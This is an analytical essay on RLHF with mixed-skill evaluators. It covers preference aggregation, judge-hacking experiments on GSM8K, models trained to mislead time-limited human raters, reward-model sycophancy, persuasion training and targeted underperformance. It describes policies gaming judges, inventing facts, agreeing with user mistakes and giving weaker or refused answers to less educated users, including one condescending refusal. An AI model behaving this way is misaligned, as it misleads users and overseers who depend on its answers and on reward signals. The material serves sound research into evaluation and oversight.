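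A Borda count gives every vote the same weight, regardless of what the voter knows or how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poorer students. Leaving the grant out hurts the poorer students far more than it helps the majority, but a comparison records only which answer someone preferred. Similarly, a doctor who spots a dangerous dose and a patient who likes a tidier layout each get one vote. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit of each answer from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

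The rule also complicates the reassuring result about random error. If each evaluator's reliability is the same for every pair, pooling keeps any number of answers in the right order. If some answers are harder to judge than others, it may not. Take three invented answers to a medical question:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| Excellent but technical, against average | 51% |
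| Excellent but technical, against bad | 55% |
| Average, against bad | 99% |

Evaluators can barely judge the technical answer, so their choices are close to guesses whenever it appears. They still choose it more often than not against each of the other two answers. But it wins only 53% of its comparisons, while the answer of average quality wins 74%, so the reward model ranks the average-quality answer first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can be wrong even when the majority chooses correctly in every pair. They guarantee the correct order only when the noise is alike across answers.

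The ranking can also depend on which answers developers include. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising a third answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even though no one's preferences have changed.

A Borda count tends to favour an answer that few people object to. Halpern and colleagues point out that it can rank a broadly acceptable answer above one that more people prefer in a direct comparison, and that critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. This fits the prediction that, when evaluators differ in skill, training settles on answers that please the weaker evaluators and are still acceptable to the stronger ones.

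### Why experts cannot outvote anyone

If two lay people and two experts all rated the same pair of answers, a developer could see the experts disagreeing with the lay people and decide to follow the experts. If the pair has only one rating, the developer has nothing to compare it with. An expert still decides the label of the pair she rates, but the reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs, most of them rated by other people, so her influence on the final score is only her share of the ratings.

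Preference datasets commonly have one rating per pair. The summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues collected a single rating for most of its data, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) mentions another dataset that assigns one labeller to most comparisons. MultiPref is an exception, with 10,461 comparisons that each have two ratings from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Yet *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref using only one of the four ratings, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

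Several ratings per pair do not help by themselves, if the developer only takes a majority vote. With weak evaluators who prefer the polished wrong answer 80% of the time and strong ones who prefer it 10% of the time, the results are:

| Share of weak evaluators | Wrong answer wins with one vote | Wrong answer wins with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 32% |
| 70% | 59% | 63% |

Voting therefore improves the labels when there are enough strong evaluators and makes them worse otherwise. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take majority votes before training. Taking a majority vote replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks an answer by how many head-to-head contests it wins and ignores the size of each majority.

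An expert could gain some influence by voting dishonestly. Borda counts are known to give voters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues mention. An expert who expects a popular wrong answer to do well could lower its average by voting against it even when the alternative is worse. She would have to know how the other evaluators were going to vote, and her dishonest votes would corrupt the data in a different way.

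*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that its reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed over which was better as when they agreed. This held even when the models were trained on every annotator's label, which in theory should produce a small gap for contested pairs. The reward would not show a policy trained on it that the evaluators had been divided.

### Three answers, with and without a clue

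The effect of pooling depends heavily on whether the policy has information about who will rate its answer. Suppose the policy can produce any of three answers to a question, and evaluators give each one a thumbs-up or nothing. The approval rates are invented, and the last three columns show the average rate for different shares of weak evaluators.

| Answer | Weak evaluators | Strong evaluators | Average, 5% weak | Average, 50% weak | Average, 95% weak |
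|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 60% | 90% | 88.5% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| Polished and correct | 85% | 88% | 87.9% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Polished and wrong | 90% | 30% | 33.0% | 60.0% | 87.0% |

In the blind case, the policy has no information about the evaluator, so it does best by giving everyone the answer with the highest average rating. If *w* is the share of weak evaluators, the plain correct answer averages 0.90 − 0.30*w*, the polished correct one 0.88 − 0.03*w*, and the polished wrong one 0.30 + 0.60*w*. The polished correct answer overtakes the plain one when *w* passes 0.02/0.27, or about 7%. The wrong answer leads only when *w* passes 0.58/0.63, or about 92%. Between those shares, everyone gets the polished correct answer, which weak evaluators rate much higher than the plain one and strong evaluators rate slightly lower.

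When the policy can identify which group an evaluator belongs to, it can choose separately for each group. Strong evaluators get the plain correct answer, which they approve 90% of the time. Weak evaluators get the polished wrong answer, because they approve it 90% of the time and the polished correct one only 85%. The share of weak evaluators no longer affects which answer they get, even if they are one user in a thousand. With equal numbers of each group, average approval rises from 86.5% to 90%, while the share of correct answers falls from 100% to 50%.

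An imperfect clue to the evaluator's skill can work, because the policy can use its estimated probability that the evaluator is weak in place of *w*. It would then give the wrong answer only when that probability exceeded 92%, so a faint hint in the user's vocabulary would not be enough here. The drift penalty reduces the effect further. If the three answers were equally likely before training and τ is 0.1, identified weak evaluators would get the wrong answer about 60% of the time and the polished correct one about 37%.

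Much of this assumes that weak evaluators prefer the polished wrong answer to an equally polished correct one. If they approved the wrong answer 84% of the time instead of 90%, the policy would give them the polished correct answer and no one would be misled. The assumption fails in the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, where lay people accepted accurate AI answers slightly more often than inaccurate ones, so rewarding their approval would still favour accuracy overall. The assumption is more plausible where the truth is unwelcome, such as when the user has already said what she believes. Experiments on targeting test whether trained policies exploit such differences between evaluators.

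The example also assumes that the policy can always write a polished correct answer. On a hard problem, it may only be able to produce an honest but awkward answer or a smooth but wrong one. The wrong answer then earns the higher reward in the blind case once more than two thirds of the evaluators are weak.

Finally, the strong evaluators have to catch the error. The blind case becomes much less safe as they miss it more often:

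| Strong evaluators' approval of the wrong answer | Share of weak evaluators at which it wins in the blind case |
|---|---|
| 30% | 92% |
| 60% | 85% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 85% | 38% |
| 92% | 0% |

In the last row, strong evaluators approve the wrong answer more often than either correct answer, so it wins even if every evaluator is strong. It also wins for strong evaluators in the identified case. Everyone then gets the same wrong answer, so there is no targeting, and neither hiding the evaluator's identity nor giving experts more weight would help.

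### What reward models over-reward

Real reward models also distort the votes, an effect this section has left out so far. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far reward models and people differ in their response to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference.

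The four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. The models scored the version with jargon higher 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance, while people preferred it only 20.9% of the time. They scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of those pairs. The models also favored list formatting, but only about as much as people did.

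Flattery was another exception to the pattern. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The language-model judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it far more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. A developer who replaced human raters with judges like these to avoid flattery would probably have increased it.

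Weak evaluators' tastes don't fully explain these differences. Most of the people in the study were crowd workers, and they rejected padding and jargon when little else differed. (The researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required expert knowledge.) Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a source in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. Where only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and where only one had a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data, technical or well-organised answers may also be more informative, so a reward model can learn to treat these features as signs of quality and keep rewarding them when the quality is absent. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

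*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the same process for length, where RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference already in the data. It also lists reward-model biases towards overconfidence, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

Retraining can reduce some biases in reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the rejected answer had extra padding, jargon or vagueness. The reward models' preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%, while their score on a general test of reward models fell by about 0.9%. The method did not work for flattery, where disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had favored flattery less often than people did even before retraining.

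Reward models handle a flattering tone better than they handle agreement with a false belief. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggests an answer. The suggestion swayed all five, although it swayed the four newer ones much less than the older one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia generated 128 answers to each of many questions, 64 that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

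Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and made correction more common on the rest. By their analysis, this effect is strongest when the starting model is about equally likely to agree or correct, and nearly disappears when it is confident of the answer.

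They also conjecture that the leaning will be worse when users rate the replies to their own questions, because a separate rater may not share the user's misconception. They did not test this, but chatbot users' votes are ratings of this kind.

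## Training against weak and strong judges

In the three-answer example, a policy with no information about its evaluators stays correct as long as there are enough strong evaluators and they catch the errors. Most experiments on policies without this information use one kind of evaluator at a time. Each experiment needs to compare approval with correctness, and the training evaluator's verdict with that of a stronger evaluator.

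### People with a few minutes to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice, and another to write programs that solve problems. They then showed people answers from before and after training without telling them which was which. Evaluators had three minutes for the reading task, where they could consult the passage, and ten minutes for the programming task, where they could run their own tests.

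For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

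| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rises of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points do not come from a change in which questions it failed. They do not come from a few gullible people either, since 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers.

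An evaluator with more time would have caught many of these errors. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and each programming problem had 34 tests on average. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators depended more on the few tests they wrote. In the reading task, it invented statistics and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself.

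Wen and colleagues also trained the models with correctness as the reward. The models then answered correctly more often, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, so the problem came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

In 2025, other researchers examined the published code and found that the reading task was much less realistic than it had seemed. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length, and most questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. The policy therefore had to guess, and its reward depended on how good the argument sounded. When the researchers repeated the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

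They then reran the Chatbot Arena version, this time giving both models the full story, replacing the old model with a newer one that could handle longer texts, and having the policy reason before it answered. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped considerably, although the reward still did not rise at accuracy's expense. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the old answer format as well as the missing text.

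This was the only setting they reran. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had produced the 24.1-point rise. For programming, they only inspected the data, and found that training had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

The original authors replied that popular training software often truncates text, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argued that a person in a hurry cannot check a long document either. They still regard the result as unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception.

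The human measurements still hold. People did accept more wrong answers after training, even though they could see the passage and the reward model could not. Arguments tuned to an evaluator with no access to the facts therefore also worked on evaluators with some access. The programming result is also less affected, since its reward was openly a weak test. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF, with a reward model able to check the answer, would have produced the same effect on the reading task. The one corrected run instead fits the hopeful prediction, at least on correctness.

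The reply is stronger for users' ratings than for paid raters' ratings, because a developer would normally give paid raters the text. All the people in this study also had roughly similar experience. Wen and colleagues list the effect of more or less capable evaluators as an open question.

### Judges of different sizes

Skill is easier to vary when the evaluators are language models, because a researcher can replace the judge and keep everything else the same. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) varies the judge this way on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Judge hacking here means that the policy gets more approval from a judge without giving more correct answers.

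The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. After some initial training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 new problems, respectively. Wang then trained them against judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and replied yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's relative preference for "yes". For each problem, the policy wrote eight solutions, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The judges did not change during training, and nothing in the policy's input described them.

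Judges differ in how lenient they are, so Wang first set each judge's bar for acceptance at the level where it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that clear this bar. The fooled fraction *h* compares its rise with the most it could have risen:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR with the subscript 0 is the rate before training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for instance, at first accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later accepted 86%. That is a rise of 59.5 points out of a possible 73.5, so *h* is about 0.81.

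Onset is the first training step at which *h* reaches a threshold and stays there for two successive five-step windows. The table uses a threshold of 0.3 because most runs against the 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.5 late or never. The plateau is the average of *h* over steps 101 to 150. All the judges in the table are Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy is measured on the 200 new problems.

| Judge's parameters | Policy's parameters | Wrong answers accepted, start and plateau | Onset (step) | Plateau | Accuracy, start and step 150 |
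|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 45%, 99% | 14 | 0.98 | 33%, 9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 56%, 98% | 17 | 0.97 | 61%, 43% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 27%, 86% | 17 | 0.82 | 33%, 25% |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 36%, 78% | 23 | 0.65 | 61%, 59% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 16%, 47% | 49 | 0.37 | 33%, 33% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 22%, 54% | 45 | 0.41 | 61%, 61% |

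Approval rose under all three judges, but correctness did not. The smallest judge ended up accepting nearly every answer, right or wrong, and the policies lost much of their mathematical ability. The largest judge was slower to accept wrong answers and caused no such loss, but it still came to accept about half of them, and neither policy had improved by step 150. Across all 12 combinations, the largest average gain in accuracy at any point in training was under four percentage points, about the size of the measurement error.

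The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy found all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the result. Of 220 such answers that Wang and an AI assistant read, 127 had set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than the rejected ones, and often shorter. A filter for padding or odd strings would have missed them.

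To check whether the policies could learn anything from the training method, Wang rewarded them for correct answers instead. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points on 500 new problems, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 9.6, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve may have had nothing to do with the judge. But the judges did contribute to its collapse. After 150 steps, it still solved 32% of the original 200 problems with correct-answer rewards, compared with 9% under the smallest Qwen judge and 2% under a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

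A developer could easily have missed the lack of progress. With the larger policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of training samples with correct answers rose from 51% to 74%. But the samples are partly random, and early in training they moved closer to what was already the policy's most likely answer. At step 50, the most likely answer was right hardly more often than before. The same happened early on with correct-answer rewards, so it is a feature of short training runs and not a sign of judge hacking.

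#### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

A 7-billion-parameter judge might do well because it is skilled, or because it is much more capable than the policy it grades. In the second case, developers would need ever stronger judges as their policies improve. Wang compared two combinations of judge and policy to test which explanation is right. The 3-billion-parameter judge has a bigger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge has over the larger one, so if the lead were what mattered, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken at least as long to reach the 0.3 threshold. It instead reached the threshold 2.6 times sooner, and its plateau was 0.40 higher. A second pair of combinations showed the same pattern.

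This comparison measures a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Over all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation between the judge's lead and the plateau was only −0.30, which could easily be chance. Wang notes, however, that twelve points that share judges and policies are too few to rule out a relationship.

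Also, only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The best evidence on judges that really are weaker than their policies comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies debate as a remedy for reward hacking. In that study, making an already weaker judge even weaker sped up the hacking.

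A judge's size is a poor guide to its skill across model families. Against the smaller policy, the plateau was 0.37 for the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 0.67 for the Llama judge with 8 billion and 0.85 for the OLMo judge with 7 billion.

These results may not apply to commercial models. The policies were tiny, the task was grade-school mathematics, and each combination had only two to four runs. The training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the judges had to answer without reasoning first. Letting judges reason may not fully solve the problem, since Wang cites work in which policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with a stronger judge partly by giving adversarial answers. The automatic answer check also marked some correct answers as wrong, mostly for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Correcting this lowers the plateau for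 that pair from 0.41 to 0.37.

A judge's weakness also does no harm until the policy produces answers that exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave judges biases, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. The policy learned to exploit the self-praise bias and a bias towards certain wording on both datasets tested. Two other settings produced no hacking, which the paper attributes to the policy rarely writing the favoured kind of answer to begin with. With longer training or more varied answers, the policy might have exploited those weaknesses too.

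### Whether a stronger judge would notice

A second, better judge can grade the same answers as a check on the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from a different model family, and looks for a growing gap between the two scores. If one judge were merely more lenient, the gap would stay steady, so a widening gap points to something the policy has learned. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three frontier models as the second judge and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree.

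This method assumes that errors that fool one judge do not fool the others. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested that assumption with Qwen3 models that judged their own answers. Each model wrote several answers to each GSM8K problem, accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer, and then trained with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. On 1,319 new problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval stayed about level and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

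Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The last column applies Wang's formula to Zhou's figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
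| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Qwen 4 billion, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.20 |

The larger Qwen judges were fooled less than the model itself, but still badly. Skill, the gap in acceptance between correct and wrong answers, fell from 38 to 17 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter judge, although the judge had not changed. Requiring three model families to agree had limited benefit because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. Choosing answers that satisfied all three during training made this worse, raising their joint acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which had no role in this training, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

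Wang found much less transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger. The negative figure means the Llama judge accepted these answers less often than the policy's original wrong answers. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges had somewhat higher fractions, from 0.07 to 0.36, though the upper figures include some correct answers that the automatic check had misread.

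Perhaps a very weak judge has many blind spots that others don't share, so a policy can satisfy it with errors that others notice, while an error that gets past a better judge is hard for anyone to spot. That would fit both sets of results, but it is only a guess. Arithmetic slips are an obvious candidate for errors that only a weak judge would miss, but they were no more common under the weaker Qwen judges than under the strongest. Wang's Llama judge was also only slightly more skilled than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so the comparison is more between model families than between weak and strong judges. Even in Zhou's data, Llama was the family least affected by Qwen's errors.

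#### Solving the problem before judging

In Zhou's experiments, the judge's procedure matters more than its size. The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, yet it accepted most of the wrong solutions it was shown. It still accepted 72% of wrong answers when instructed to recompute the answer and reject when unsure. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the proposed solution still in view, it accepted only 1.2%.

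The judge therefore had the knowledge to be a strong evaluator, but reading a fluent solution led it to agree. According to Zhou, answering first protects against this because a judge that settles on its own answer and accepts only an exact match approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. When these judgments were used as the training reward, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy did not become more accurate.

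The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because that solution was usually wrong. An 8-billion-parameter judge did better. Essays and advice have no single answer to match, and Zhou leaves them to future work.

#### How often the policy is wrong

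Zhou obtained the dramatic figures by making the policy answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. If *a* is the policy's accuracy and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

$$\text{approval} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1-a$$

When a policy is accurate, approval can exceed correctness only slightly. When the Qwen models could reason at length, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. On a set of factual questions that the model answered truthfully 89% of the time, training produced no hacking.

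The danger of hacking is greatest for tasks at the edge of a policy's ability, where evaluators also have the most trouble. It extends beyond arithmetic to programming. Zhou had a judge pick its favourite of 16 attempts at each of 120 programming problems. The judge approved almost every favourite, but only 29% of them worked, compared with 27% for a single attempt. Hacking does not always occur, even under identical settings. In a repeat with a Gemma model, it appeared in three of five such runs.

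#### When the weaker judge measures the result

A developer who checks a finished model with a weak judge may miss that something is wrong. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 judge the same responses from five models. The models had answered questions about cause and effect and then received criticism, some of it unjustified. Chang and Geng call a model discerning if it gives up fewer than 25% of its correct answers under criticism and corrects more answers than it spoils, and sycophantic if it meets neither condition.

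GPT-4o assessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as discerning, finding that it gave up 17% of its correct answers and corrected 30 more answers than it made wrong. GPT-5.2, the stronger judge, assessed the same responses as sycophantic, finding that the model gave up 33% of its correct answers and made 11 more answers wrong than it corrected. Two other models also received a worse label from GPT-5.2. Both judges labeled Llama 3.3 70B discerning and GPT-4o sycophantic, so GPT-4o kept that label when it judged itself.

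Nobody trained a model on these verdicts, so they aren't direct evidence of what training would do. Chang and Geng also assume the stronger judge is more accurate, which is likely, but two judges alone can't establish it. If the stronger judge is right, a developer who relied on GPT-4o would have seen no reason to correct Claude's behaviour and would have rewarded some responses in which Claude gave in.

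### Varied audiences and mixed pools

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried to imitate the variety among real evaluators. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each model wrote two versions of a text, the characters voted, and training reinforced the version the majority preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

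Approval generally rose, and the behaviour that El and Zou were watching for, such as misdescribing a product or inventing a figure, rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The increases sound larger than they are. The biggest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the share of Qwen's posts containing a number absent from the source article. One of those posts reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had said at least 78. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the audience liked its posts more.

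Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them over pitches from before training in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly as often as the simulated audience had. But only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.3% before training, so most of the added appeal must have come from something other than false claims. That fits a policy that mainly adds polish and is occasionally wrong about things its audience can't check.

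This audience could not check the claims in the competing texts, because it did not see the product description, biography or article behind them. GPT-4o, which had the source, flagged the false claims afterwards, and its labels mostly agreed with human ones on a sample of 100. An evaluator with the source would therefore have noticed the false claims. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise made-up claims more than the simulated users did.

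The 20 characters also differed in personality but not in skill, since the same model made every decision. A second audience came closer to varying skill, with random profiles that included low, medium or high education. Populist language and misleading sales claims again became more common, by 19% and 18% on average, but invented figures in campaign statements showed no average change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou did not report results by education level, and GPT-4o-mini may not have become worse at spotting errors when told to play someone with little schooling.

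No published experiment seems to have mixed weak and strong evaluators in one training pool and varied their proportions. The closest experiments combine several judges in a fixed way, as Zhou did with three model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also combined the judgments of several language models into one reward. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as the policy learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

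The existing results suggest two possible outcomes for a mixed pool of evaluators. If the errors that fool a weak judge don't fool stronger ones, as in Wang's test with the smallest Qwen judge, even a modest share of strong evaluators would discourage those errors. Accuracy should then hold up until weak evaluators dominate the pool. If the policy can instead find errors that fool every judge, as it did when Zhou trained it against three at once, adding strong evaluators would change little unless they worked out the answer themselves. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by drawing each rating from Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter or 7-billion-parameter judge, raising the weaker judge's share in steps, and measuring accuracy at each step.

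## What a model can infer about its evaluator

The policies in those experiments received no information about who would judge them, but a chatbot in ordinary use often receives a good deal. A user's first message may show that she is a nurse, a teenager or still learning English. The model may be able to infer such a trait without using it. It may also adapt, giving her a different answer than it would give someone else, and it may do so to gain her approval. These are separate abilities, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Adaptation is often harmless, as it is when a good teacher explains the same fact differently to a child and to a colleague.

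### What users and raters reveal

The wording of a question often shows how much its writer knows. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) measured how much a model can infer from it. They recruited 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business, and gave each student one task in each subject to work through with a chatbot. The website recorded every keystroke, and the students rated their own expertise for each of their 1,270 queries on a five-step scale from novice to expert. GPT-4.1 then estimated the student's expertise for each query from the text, from a summary of the typing (speed, pauses between keys and use of the backspace key), or from both. Students who knew a subject typed its technical terms faster and more evenly.

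| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error, in steps on the scale |
|---|---|
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Wording only | 0.49 |
| Wording and typing | 0.40 |

Earlier systems relied on cruder evidence, such as a fixed profile of the user's background and attitudes, or all of her queries in a session. Park and colleagues report a 65.7% reduction in average error from the best of the earlier systems they tested, which had an average error of 1.16. But just over half of the queries were rated "novice", and a program that always answered "novice" would have had a lower average error than that system, about 0.95. Compared with that program, the reduction is 58%, which is still large.

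The system's prompt also included ten queries from the same student, each with her own rating of her expertise, which a chatbot meeting a stranger would lack. From these, GPT-4.1 could often have worked out that she considered herself an expert in chemistry and a novice in business, and then predicted her rating for a new query mostly from its topic. The results therefore apply best to users whom a model already has some record of. They also measure expertise as the students saw it, so an overconfident novice counts as an expert. An ordinary chatbot normally receives only the finished text, without typing data, but wording alone gave most of the accuracy.

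A model can also learn who a user is from information outside her questions. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code puts the e-mail address of the user's account into the model's input, and that its memory files collect facts about her over time. A model may also find her name in settings and personal files, and can recognise some authors from their style alone. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a name and a profession and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people they tried.

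A model can infer far less about paid raters. A rater typically compares answers to a question that someone else wrote, so the wording gives clues about that other person. The reward model's score combines her choice with many others, so the policy can't learn whether she in particular was careful. But if the developer sends medical questions to doctors, the policy may learn that medical answers get stricter grading.

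The exception is a rater who chats with the model herself and then rates its replies, as voters on Chatbot Arena do. The policy's input includes her questions, misunderstandings and reactions, and she also supplies the reward. The same is true of a user who clicks thumbs up, which is why training on user feedback is the most direct way for a policy to learn targeting.

### Different answers for different users

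ExPerT is designed to adapt its replies to the user's expertise. For each query, the students rated an ordinary reply and one written for the level of expertise they had just reported. The fitted replies averaged 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the ordinary ones. Because the fitted replies were based on the students' own ratings of their expertise and not GPT-4.1's estimates, the difference shows the gain a system would get if it inferred expertise perfectly. Training a policy on such satisfaction scores would reward it for adapting to expertise even if nobody instructed it to. The scores do not show whether the fitted replies were more or less accurate.

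Adaptation can also make answers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user, usually invented, before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied the user's education, country and command of English. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

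On TruthfulQA, all three models gave fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers than they did without a biography. The effect was weaker on SciQ, where Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, but the evidence for Llama was less strong and GPT-4's small drop could have been chance. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

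Refusals explain part of Claude's drop in accuracy. The study measures accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as an error does. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given, while the other two models refused about as rarely with a biography as without one. In one refusal, Claude said that the terminology seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

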